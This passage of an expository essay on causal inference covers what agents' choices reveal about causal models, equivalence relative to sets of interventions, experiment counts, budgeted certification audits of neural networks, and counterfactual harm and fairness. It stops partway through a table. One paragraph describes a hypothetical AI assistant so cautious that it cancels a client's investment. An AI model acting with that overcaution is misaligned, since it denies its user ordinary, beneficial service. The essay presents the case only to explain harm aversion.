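The causal model revealed by an agent's preferences may be wrong. In a town where model B is true, a resident can have perfectly consistent preferences that reveal model A. Theorems of this type show that an agent behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility with some world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it might be possible to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that has learned nothing about its surroundings and picks its actions at random.

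We can learn about the world from an agent's behaviour only if we assume that the agent is successful. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that still does well after someone intervenes on its environment. They represent the agent as a rule that takes a description of the intervention and returns a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same definition.

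A guessing game shows how their method works. Someone guesses whether a randomly chosen resident sleeps well, and gets 3 points for correctly guessing "well" and 1 point for correctly guessing "badly". It is better to guess "well" whenever the chance of good sleep is above one quarter. Now suppose that with probability $q$ a researcher gets the resident to walk, and otherwise somebody keeps the resident awake all night. The guesser knows $q$, but not which of the two happened. The chance of good sleep is

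$$q \times P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$$

so an optimal guesser switches from "badly" to "well" when $q$ reaches $0.25 / P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$. If A is true, this happens at about 0.28, and if B or C is true, at 0.5. By watching where the guess changes, we can work out the true effect of walking without ever seeing how anyone sleeps.

Richens and Everitt generalise this by proving that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, the optimal policies under enough interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. The proof works backwards from the utility. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that can steer its utility despite disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them,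 and so on.

"Enough interventions" is a lot. The agent must respond optimally to every mixture of what Richens and Everitt call *local* interventions, on every variable in the environment, including those it can't see. A local intervention changes a variable without looking at any other, for instance by fixing it, reversing it or adding 1 to it. There are further conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect any of the environmental variables on which its utility depends. The guessing game meets this condition, but a resident's own decision to walk doesn't if A is true.
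- No single policy may be best in every environment, since an agent with such a policy would have no need to learn anything.
- The list of variables must include all common causes, and the analyst must know the utility function.

The last of these differs greatly from Halpern and Piermont, who recover beliefs and values together, because here the values are given and the facts are inferred from behaviour.

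### What "almost all" leaves out

The exceptions are cases in which a cause influences the agent's utility without changing the expected utility of any decision. In Richens and Everitt's example, $X$ controls only how widely $Y$ varies around an average of zero, and the utility is the decision plus $Y$. Changing $X$ makes the utility more or less variable but leaves the expected utility of every decision the same, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about $X$. (Strictly speaking, the example also breaks the second condition, because the same decision is best whatever happens to $Y$.) Such exact balances have probability zero in the same sense as the exceptions to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

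The guessing game fails to separate B from C for a reason other than this kind of coincidence. Points depend only on the guess and on sleep, and walking has no influence on sleep in B or C, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour in the game will reveal what causes walking. To find out whether the pill makes people walk, we would need a game that also awards points for guesses about walking. Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns the true causal model, thus has nearly the same limit as Halpern and Piermont's, which concerns the agent's beliefs. Behaviour reveals the causes of what an agent cares about but may not reveal the rest of the causal model.

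Real agents make mistakes. Richens and Everitt measure these by *regret*, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention, we can still recover an approximate causal model, though it may miss weak causal links. For small $\delta$, the model's errors grow at most in proportion to $\delta$. In the guessing game, if regret is at most 0.1, we can place the effect of walking between 0.82 and 1 if A is true, and between 0.45 and 0.56 if B is true, so we can still tell A from B. At a regret of about 0.29 the ranges meet, and a guesser who switches at $q = 0.36$ would satisfy the bound in both towns.

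Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions, and so must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms to keep treating patients well.

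The conclusion is partly built into the assumptions, because asking for the best policy after every intervention is already asking about interventions. But the guesser gives only guesses, and the theorem shows that these are enough to work out how hidden variables affect one another. These policies almost always determine the effects of actions, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues showed that observations almost never do.

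The theorem doesn't show how an agent could acquire such policies. A guesser trained only on the survey would have no way to choose between switching at 0.28 and switching at 0.5. Richens and Everitt similarly conclude that training image classifiers and similar systems to cope with interventions includes a hidden causal discovery problem, which can't be solved with passive data without further assumptions.

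### Agents that change their surroundings

The first condition excludes most ordinary actions, including the decision to walk. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents which adapt to interventions must have learned the causal model, even when their own decisions affect the environment. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an agent that controls a garden sprinkler, which earns utility when the grass is wet and loses some for using water.

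The workshop paper works through a case much like the walking decision. The agent's decision affects a variable $B$, and the analyst wants to know whether $B$ affects another variable, $A$. The agent gets 1 point if its decision matches $A$. The analyst sets $B=0$ with probability $q$ and $A=1$ otherwise, and finds that the agent's best decision changes at $q = 5/7$. The two decisions are equally good at that point, so $A=0$ must have probability one half, and

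$$P(A=0 \mid do(B=0)) = \frac{0.5}{5/7} = 0.7$$

Repeating this with $B=1$ gives 0.1, so $B$ affects $A$. But the method works only if the analyst already knows which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. For the walking decision, we would have to be told that people who decide to walk do walk. We could then discover whether walking improves their sleep.

### New goals instead of new environments

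Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if nobody changes its environment but people keep giving it new goals. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "persuade a resident to walk, see them sleep well, then do the same with the next resident", or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. The environment is finite and the agent can see all of it. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth $n$.

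They show how to recover the probability of each next state after each action from the agent's choices alone. The method is to offer the agent two goals that exclude each other and see which one it pursues. Suppose, for example, that it can aim for at least 70 of the next 100 persuaded residents to sleep well, or for fewer than 70, and has to commit itself with its first move. A competent agent will choose the first if A is true and the second if B is true. For a true probability $P$, the error of the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

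$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If persuading people to walk gives good sleep with probability 0.9, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as an optimal agent on goals of depth 101 reveals that probability to within 0.045. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often as an optimal agent reveals it equally precisely if the goals have depth 901. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

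Long goals are essential because an agent that aims only at the next outcome can be optimal without any such model. Richens and colleagues prove that this agent's policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities. Halpern and Piermont can learn more from single decisions because they have the agent's full ranking of actions, including ones it would never choose, while a policy specifies only the best action.

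The recovered model predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it may not include every causal arrow. Richens and colleagues consider two variables that change at the same time, where one affects the other within each step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each next state is after each action, and these probabilities are almost always compatible with an arrow in either direction.

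In the town example, whether the agent must learn which model is right depends on what it can do. If it can get people to walk, A and B give different probabilities, and an agent that is good at long goals must have learned which is right. If it can choose which street to survey next but can't influence anyone's walking or sleep, A and B can give the same probabilities for everything it will see, and it can pursue any goal about walkers and good sleepers equally well with either model. It would need to know the direction of the arrow only if someone else began to intervene, for instance by handing out pills on some of the streets, and it had to adjust its plans before seeing the effects.

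## Which actions count in the test?

If people in the town can only start or stop walking, models B and C predict the same results for every available action. Once a shop sells a pill that guarantees good sleep, their predictions differ, because B predicts that the pill makes residents more likely to walk and C does not. The claim that two models "differ under action" is therefore incomplete without a list of the actions.

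### Equivalence relative to a set of interventions

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a set of interventions. Two models $M$ and $M'$ are equivalent relative to $\mathcal{I}$ if

$$P_M(v \mid do(i)) = P_{M'}(v \mid do(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } \mathcal{I}$$

and every combination of values $v$. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, restrict the set in this way because some interventions have no clear counterpart in the real world. (They also require the models to have the same observational distribution, which amounts to counting "leave everything alone" as one of the interventions.)

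Their example has three variables, and $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ are independent noises with mean 0 and variance 1. In one model $Z_2$ affects $Z_1$:

$$Z_2 := N_2, \qquad Z_1 := Z_2 + N_1$$

In the other, $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$:

$$Z_1 := \sqrt{2}\,N_1, \qquad Z_2 := \tfrac{1}{2}Z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}N_2$$

Both models have the same third equation, $Z_3 := Z_1 + 5Z_2 + N_3$. They are observationally equivalent, since in each of them $Z_1$ has variance 2, $Z_2$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Interventions have these results:

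| Intervention | If $Z_2$ affects $Z_1$ | If $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set $Z_1$ to 3 | $Z_2$ has mean 0, variance 1 | $Z_2$ has mean 1.5, variance 0.5 |
| Set $Z_2$ to 3 | $Z_1$ has mean 3, variance 1 | $Z_1$ has mean 0, variance 2 |
| Set $Z_3$ to anything | $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ stay as they were | The same |
| Set both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | $Z_3$ has mean $Z_1 + 5Z_2$, variance 1 | The same |

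Someone who can only set $Z_3$ can't tell these models apart, but someone who can set $Z_1$ or $Z_2$ alone can. The last row, which follows from the equations, shows that intervening on more variables doesn't always reveal more. Setting $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ together cuts the arrow that the models disagree about, so the models predict the same result.

The 2011 paper *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* gives the corresponding definition for causal graphs. Its main result assumes that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment, because setting a variable hides what normally affects it.

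How precisely an intervention picks out its target also matters. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes two versions of a simulated gene network, with a hidden activator and a hidden repressor swapped. The two versions produced indistinguishable data without interventions, and also with interventions when it was not specified which regulator was hit. When the target was specified, the results hardly overlapped.

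Adding interventions to $\mathcal{I}$ can separate models that were equivalent, but it can never make separate models equivalent. We can therefore arrange the possible sets from narrow to wide.

### Available, possible and conceivable

The narrowest reasonable set of actions contains those this agent can take now. A wider set contains those any agent could take at some time. The widest contains every conceivable action. "Conceivable" is Peirce's word, and by 1905 he counted tests that nobody ever carries out. No source applies these three sets to values, so the comparison here is an inference.

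Suppose a historian finds our walking survey in an archive, long after everyone in it has died. The historian hopes these people walked because they felt rested, not because their working hours made them walk. The hope is correct if B is true and mistaken if C is true. Suppose also that doctors at the time could persuade patients to walk, but nobody could give a person good sleep directly.

| Interventions that count | Which models differ | Could the historian's hope refer to something? |
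|---|---|---|
| What the historian can do now | None: A, B and C are one model | No |
| What anyone could have done | A differs from B and C | No |
| What is conceivable | All three differ | Yes |

If the historian instead hoped that walking had done these people good, the middle row would change. Because a doctor could have run a trial of walking, that hope could refer to something under the second set as well as the third.

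The second set is hard to define. Perhaps a chemist of the time could have invented a sleeping pill with more money or better luck. Whether B and C are one model depends on whether we count that as something anyone "could have done". It seems strange that the content of a hope about walkers should depend on the history of chemistry.

### The case for each end

The argument for counting only a narrow set of actions is that a difference nobody can act on does not help anyone decide what to do. A resident who can only walk or stay at home should stay at home in both B and C, so learning which is true would not change the resident's decision. The historian's hope is even less useful, since nothing the historian does will affect anybody in the survey.

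Pepinsky (2014), in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, describes a similar view of experiments. If we care only about the average difference between a treated group and an untreated one, we have defined what we want to learn as whatever happens when we intervene, and it doesn't much matter that rival causal structures could produce the same result. But Pepinsky thinks the real justification for experiments is the broader goal of learning about the causal structure of the world.

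The argument for a wide set is that values shouldn't change when an agent gains a new tool. Suppose someone wants their neighbours to walk because they feel rested. While nobody can influence sleep directly, this wish refers to nothing under the narrow set. Once a pharmacy starts selling the pill, the wish refers to something, even though the person wants the same thing as before. The narrow set also implies that if the pharmacist had the pill a week before anyone else, the pharmacist could have had this wish that week while the customers could not.

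An agent with a narrow set of actions also has a practical problem when the new tool arrives. If it treated B and C as one model, its utility function gives them the same value whenever the outcomes are the same. Once the models separate, the function doesn't specify whether the agent would prefer B or C to be true. An agent that kept them separate from the start doesn't have this problem, but keeping every distinction takes memory. In Emadi's example with 21 variables, specifying which of the observationally equivalent models is right takes 100 bits.

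The argument for a narrow set of actions seems right about plans, which only have to cover what the agent can do. It seems weak about goals, because people normally keep a goal while they look for new ways to reach it. A difficulty with the wide set is that "every conceivable intervention" depends on which variables we have thought of.

### When every experiment on the list gives the same result

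*Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) shows how much can depend on the list of actions. In its example, $x$ affects $y$ and $y$ affects $z$. There are also two hidden variables: $u$, which affects $x$ and $z$, and $v$, which affects $y$ and $z$. The question is whether $x$ also affects $z$ directly.

He gives a pair of models, one with the direct arrow and one without, that have the same observational distribution and predict the same results for every experiment on a single variable. Their predictions differ only if someone sets $x$ and $y$ together. Whether the models are equivalent therefore depends on how many variables an agent can set at once.

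In a second pair, even that experiment fails. The model with the direct arrow gives these probabilities that $z=1$ when someone sets $y=1$:

| $u$ | $v$ | With $x=0$ | With $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All four combinations of $u$ and $v$ are equally common, so the effects of $x$ cancel out. Eberhardt shows that no experiment on $x$, $y$ and $z$, alone or in combination, distinguishes this model from one without the arrow. An experiment that also sets $u$ and $v$ does distinguish them.

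Eberhardt uses this case to argue against accounts that define causation by possible interventions. On Woodward's definition, $x$ is not a direct cause of $z$ relative to the three observed variables, but it becomes one when we add $u$ and $v$. The action criterion depends on the choice of variables in the same way. If $x$ were a medicine and $z$ recovery, someone could reasonably care that, when $y=1$, the medicine helps half of the patients and harms the other half. Under the action criterion, that concern can refer to something only if setting $u$ and $v$ counts as an intervention.

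### How many experiments identify a graph?

The number of experiments is manageable when the variables have no hidden common causes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines study this case for $N$ variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005). They also assume no feedback, no bias in which cases enter the sample, faithfulness, and enough data to settle every question of independence.

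We can look for an arrow between two variables by randomising one and leaving the other alone. If the second variable responds, the arrow points to it. If it doesn't, the arrow points the other way or is missing, and we need another experiment to decide. That experiment can leave both variables alone or randomise only the second. Randomising both gives no information about the arrow between them.

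Testing each pair of variables separately would take more experiments than we need. With 16 variables, we can give each one a different four-digit binary number, from 0000 to 1111. In the first experiment we randomise the variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the four experiments randomises exactly one of them. The only problem is the variable numbered 1111, which every experiment randomises. Adding one round of passive observation solves this.

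| Variables we can randomise at once | Experiments needed in the worst case | With $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | $\log_2 N + 1$ | 5 |
| At most $k$, with $k < N/2$ | $\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$ | 7, if $k=4$ |
| One | $N - 1$ | 15 |

(These counts include passive observation where the method uses it.)

Later work has refined these results. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (2012) proves a conjecture of Eberhardt's about choosing each experiment based on earlier ones. The fewest experiments are needed if each one does as much as possible to break up the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another by arrows of unknown direction. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) finds that, under further assumptions about the model, a number of experiments proportional to $\log N$ can be enough even when nobody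 knows what the experiments changed and the causal variables are not measured directly.

Hidden common causes make the graph harder to identify. Eberhardt (2013) shows that, without further assumptions, identifying it can take an experiment that sets all but one of the observed variables, and in the worst case a series of large experiments. If every effect is linear, experiments on one variable at a time are again enough.

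Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, seek a summary graph rather than the full graph. It shows only the observed variables but allows for hidden common causes and biased samples, such as those missing cells that died before measurement. They prove that one experiment on each observed variable is enough to recover this summary, and that in the worst case none of these experiments can be left out.

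The town follows the same pattern. If we could rule out hidden common causes, the survey and a trial of walking would be enough to choose between A and B. To choose among A, B and C, we may also need a trial of the pill.

### Putting a price on actions

Many actions are possible but expensive, so sorting actions into those that count and those that don't is crude. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no boundary with a cost. They start from an admissible family of interventions, which specifies what an experimenter may set, how many variables they may set at once, and which results they can see. In the simplest version, each variable has a cost, and the cost of an intervention is the sum of the costs of the variables it changes from their observed values.

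The *separation cost* of two models is the price of the cheapest admissible intervention with different results in them. If there is none, the cost is infinite. Take a resident who neither walks nor sleeps well, and suppose that persuading them to walk costs 1 and the pill costs 3. With the background inputs used for Halpern and Piermont's theorem ($U=0$, $N=0$), the separation costs are:

| Models | Cheapest intervention that separates them | Separation cost |
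|---|---|---|
| A and B | Get the resident to walk | 1 |
| A and C | Get the resident to walk | 1 |
| B and C | Give the resident the pill | 3 |

For someone who can spend up to 2, models B and C are equivalent, but A differs from both. At a limit of 3, all three differ. Raising the limit can only split groups of equivalent models, so choosing between a narrow and a wide set of actions becomes a matter of choosing the limit.

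Khanzadeh and colleagues then prove that no amount of observation can remove the need for experiments. Let $R(P,P')$ be the share of admissible interventions within the budget on which models $P$ and $P'$ disagree. For any method that learns only from observations, there is some model that fits the data for which the method's expected error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \max_{P,P'} R(P,P')$$

where the maximum is over all pairs of models that fit the data. The proof is short. A method that sees only observations gives the same answers whether $P$ or $P'$ is true. The two models disagree on a share $R(P,P')$ of the interventions, and on each of those any answer is wrong for at least one of them. The errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least $R(P,P')$, so one of them is at least half of it. If getting this resident to walk is the only intervention within the budget, A and B disagree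 about all of them, and the floor is one half. Observing more residents doesn't lower it.

Experiments can remove this error. The method that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose starts with every candidate model that fits the observations and repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest admissible intervention about which two of the remaining candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

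Testing stops when no intervention within the budget would distinguish between the remaining candidate models. If the true model was among the candidates at the start, every remaining candidate predicts the same results as the true model for every admissible intervention within the budget, including those that nobody carried out. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a *certificate*. The experimenter can check the stopping condition without knowing which model is true.

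With a budget limit of 2 per intervention, the method would have us persuade our resident to walk. If the resident still slept badly, we would discard A and stop with B and C. The certificate would cover getting the resident to walk but not the pill. This gives the action criterion a practical way to decide when to stop looking for differences, although Khanzadeh and colleagues do not discuss values.

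Any method that correctly certifies a budget must incur at least the highest separation cost among the rivals it has to rule out. If each intervention has only two possible results, distinguishing $C$ groups of equivalent models takes at least $\log_2 C$ interventions in the worst case. Even deciding whether a separating intervention exists within the budget is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

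### Red and green digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the digit on the left; otherwise, it selects the one on the right. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, higher digits are close to red and lower ones close to green, so a network could get every label right by using either the digits' shapes or their colours.

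Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels do. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, so that some images showed large green digits, the rate fell to 3%.

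The researchers then audited other networks, which they had built so that they could check the true answers. The auditor knew how each network behaved on images where colour follows size, and could recolour a digit on a scale from 0 for green to 1 for red. The researchers measured the effort of an audit by the total change in hue. When each intervention could change the hue by at most 0.5, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total change of 4.0. Choosing interventions at random, with the same stopping rule, required a total change of 33.9. In all 1,728 runs in which the truth was among the candidates, the certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability for every admissible intervention. Without interventions, an auditor's forecasts would be off by at least 0.16 on average for some network that fitted the same observations.

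The guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is correct. Every candidate assumed that a certain internal unit, which registers whether the pointer is large, decides which digit the network selects. Three of the networks had a bypass, in which a separate component made that decision and changing the unit had no effect. The method tests only predictions on which the candidates differ. Since all the candidates predicted the same result from changing the unit, the method never checked it. When the auditor could set this unit directly and had a budget of 1, 97% of runs ended with a worthless certificate, and the procedure gave no warning.

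The same thing could happen in the town if A is true but an official considers only B and C. Both imply that walking has no effect on sleep, so the method would not run a trial of walking. With a limit of 2, it would stop at once and certify that walking is useless.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend some random checks as a safeguard. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the worthless certificates. If the surviving candidates are wrong about a share $\rho$ of interventions, it takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks to reduce the chance of missing the error to $\beta$. For example, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching candidates that are wrong about one intervention in twenty.

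Two models can agree about the effects of every action admitted to the test and both be wrong about the world. Under the action criterion, their agreement is a reason to treat them as one model, but not to trust either.

### Experiments on a different variable

Sometimes the intervention that matters most is unavailable, but another one can replace it. *CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) calls the replacement a *surrogate experiment*. Its example has two models, $Z \rightarrow T \rightarrow Y$ and $Y \rightarrow T \rightarrow Z$. In both, all three variables are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.65 between $Z$ and $T$ and 0.9 between $T$ and $Y$ in both models, so the models are observationally equivalent.

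$Z$ could be how much time someone spends with a dog, $T$ how much they walk, and $Y$ how well they sleep. Either spending time with dogs makes people walk more and walking improves their sleep, or sleeping well makes people walk more and walking more leads them to spend more time with dogs. Suppose nobody can make anyone walk, but a charity can lend out dogs by lottery.

| Average of $Y$ | $Z \rightarrow T \rightarrow Y$ | $Y \rightarrow T \rightarrow Z$ |
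|---|---|---|
| If someone sets $Z = z$ | $0.585z$ | 0 |
| If someone sets $T = 2$ | 1.8 | 0 |

The lottery shows which column of forecasts to trust for walking, even though nobody has intervened on walking. If people who get more time with a dog sleep better, the left column is correct.

Gao and colleagues tried this with a program trained on many simulated causal models to forecast the results of interventions. The data came from the causal model $Z \rightarrow T \rightarrow Y$, and the program had to predict $Y$ after someone set $T=2$. With 256 passive observations, its error score was 1.054, compared with 0.589 for a perfect forecast. Adding 64 more passive observations reduced the score only to 1.038, while adding 64 cases from an experiment on $Z$ instead reduced it to 0.785.

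Surrogate experiments make a narrow set of interventions less restrictive than it seems. An agent that can lend out dogs but can't make anyone walk has only one kind of intervention in its set, but that is enough to distinguish the two models, which also disagree about the effect of walking. So under the action criterion, even this agent could have a value about whether walking improves sleep.

A surrogate has to be connected to the question in the right way. Gao and colleagues note that an experiment on a variable with no links to $T$ or $Y$ reveals nothing about how $T$ and $Y$ are related. Weichwald and Peters give a less obvious case from brain research. Alcohol slows activity in three brain regions, one of which affects the other two. Researchers want to know which of those two affects the other, or whether something unrecorded affects both. Giving alcoholic beer to randomly chosen people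 doesn't help, because all of these possibilities can predict the same results. Stimulating the brain from outside the skull affects too wide an area to single out one region, and implanting electrodes in many people would be unethical. If they used the narrow set, researchers who could only experiment with beer would have to treat all the possibilities as one model.

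## Do values ever depend on differences that no intervention reveals?

Brain researchers whose only intervention is giving people beer would learn more if they could also stimulate single regions. But even full control over every recorded variable would not distinguish some pairs of models. Suppose a hospital uses a lottery to give half of its patients a treatment ($X=1$). Let $Y=1$ mean that the patient dies, and let $U$ be an unrecorded factor, such as a gene, that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the *inert model*, the treatment affects nobody. In the *mixed model*, a patient dies exactly when $X$ and $U$ differ.

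$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Inert:}\quad & Y := U \\
\text{Mixed:}\quad & Y := X \oplus U
\end{aligned}
$$

| Patients | Inert, untreated | Inert, treated | Mixed, untreated | Mixed, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ($U=0$) | Live | Live | Live | Die |
| Half ($U=1$) | Die | Die | Die | Live |

In the mixed model, the treatment kills half of the patients and saves the other half. Both models predict that a quarter of patients will fall into each combination of treatment and outcome. In both, half of the patients die whether doctors treat everyone or no one. If someone sets $Y$ directly, the lottery still assigns half of the patients to treatment. The models therefore make the same predictions about every observation and every intervention on $X$ and $Y$.

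The inert and mixed models disagree about a treated patient who died. In the inert model, the patient's $U$ was 1, so the patient would have died anyway. In the mixed model, $U$ was 0, so the patient would have lived without the treatment. If only interventions on $X$ and $Y$ count, the action criterion implies that no value can refer to this difference, so the patient's family could not even hope that the treatment didn't cause the death.

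The difference is still easy to understand. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, discuss a game in which a player wins \$10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. Either guess has the same chance of winning, but a player who guessed heads and lost would have won by guessing tails. This game has the structure of the mixed model. In a game like the inert model, the organiser would ignore the guess and flip a coin to decide whether the player wins.

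### Harm, blame and fairness

Concern about harm could be a reason to distinguish between models that agree about every intervention. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom still die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

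Their definition of harm compares how well off people are after an action with how well off the same people would have been after some default, such as no treatment. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient would live without it and die with it:

$$P(Y_{X=0}=0,\; Y_{X=1}=1)$$

The expected benefit is the probability of the reverse. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

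| | Benefit | Harm | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second treatment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Inert model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that only maximises expected utility will accept any amount of harm for an equal benefit. A *harm-averse* agent subtracts the expected harm, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the expected utility. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the hospital's treatment also relieves pain, which is worth 0.1. In the inert model, treating a patient is worth 0.6 and not treating them is worth 0.5. In the mixed model, half of the patients lose their lives and gain only the pain relief, so the expected harm is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and treating a patient is worth $0.6 - 0.45 = 0.15$.

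A harm-averse doctor would therefore treat patients if the inert model is true and refuse if the mixed model is true. Peirce's 1903 formulation allows these models to differ in meaning because it concerns conduct, while the action criterion treats them as equivalent because it concerns results. The two rules agreed about models A and B, but they disagree here, as they did about the consecrated wafer. A critic could reply that the doctor's conduct differs only because the doctor already cares about harm, and the question is whether anyone can coherently do so.

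Harm aversion is different from caution. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply the investment, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds \$10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that dislikes variable returns never makes the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, because it doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return.

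Richens and colleagues also prove that scoring only actions and outcomes can't reliably prevent harm. The two treatments for the disease suggest why. A designer could teach an agent to prefer the first treatment by penalising deaths that follow the second. But if the patients changed so that the first treatment was the one that killed people, while both survival rates stayed the same, the agent would still prefer the first.

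In their practical example, they use trial data on the drug aripiprazole to estimate that a dose slightly below the most effective one would avoid 90% of the harm and give up only 2% of the benefit. This estimate depends on an assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, and comparing groups of patients can't confirm that assumption.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defends a different account. In simple cases, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of well-being and acting otherwise would have left them better off. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) links harm to causation by asking whether one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. Its test can hold some other variables at their actual values, which helps when, for example, a second doctor would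 have given the same fatal drug if the first had not. The patient would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the second doctor did nothing, the first doctor's action made the difference. If the default is survival, both accounts imply that the treatment harmed the hospital patient who died in the mixed model but not in the inert one.

Blame raises the same issue. A court might ask for the *probability of necessity*, the chance that a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment. Wang and colleagues note that quantities like this depend on how a person's outcomes under different treatments are related, which even a randomised trial can't reveal.

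Whether a decision is discriminatory can also depend on differences that no intervention reveals. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a legal test of whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have avoided the same fate. Suppose two firms each split their job applications at random between two managers. In the first firm, one manager accepts everyone and the other rejects everyone. In the second, one manager accepts only applicants whose names suggest group A, and the other accepts only those whose names suggest group B. An experimenter who changed the names at random would find that both firms reject half of each group. But in the second firm, every rejected applicant would have been accepted with a name that suggested the other group, so only that firm violates counterfactual fairness.

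### The case for doing without counterfactuals

In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that causal inference doesn't need untestable claims about what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, restate this view and apply it to medicine. No patient can both have a treatment and go without it, so data can't show how the two outcomes are related. They argue that a doctor needs only the chance of recovery under each option, given what the doctor knows about the patient. Similarly, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* finds that ordinary influence diagrams, which show decisions, chance events and utilities, are adequate for making decisions but not for answering counterfactual questions.

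Thinking about the hidden coin doesn't improve the decision either. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's $U$ has to average over its two values, which gives the 50% chance of death that the doctor started with.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is usually a fact about what would have happened. They think the idea makes sense, if at all, only in a world where the present state and the laws of physics fix the future. Even then, it is hard to account for conditions that arise after the treatment. A gene is already there when the hospital holds its lottery. But if $U$ stood for an infection that a patient may catch next week, it would be much less clear that the same patient, left untreated, would have had the same $U$.

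### A drug that helps men and women differently

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022), the paper Dawid and Senn were responding to, begins with a similar pair of models. In a trial, 10% of patients die in both the drug group and the placebo group. In the first model, the drug affects nobody, while in the second it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. A policy maker may treat these models as equivalent, but Mueller and Pearl argue that patients would not. If the drug also relieved pain for a while, everyone would want it under the first model. Under the second, it would scare patients who could manage without the relief and give hope to those desperate enough to risk death for a cure.

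A critic could answer that someone who doesn't know which kind of patient they are has a 10% chance of dying in every case. If they only want to survive, they have no reason to react differently to the two models.

Their main example adds a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take a drug:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
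| Survey: choose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survive, of those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: survive, of those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

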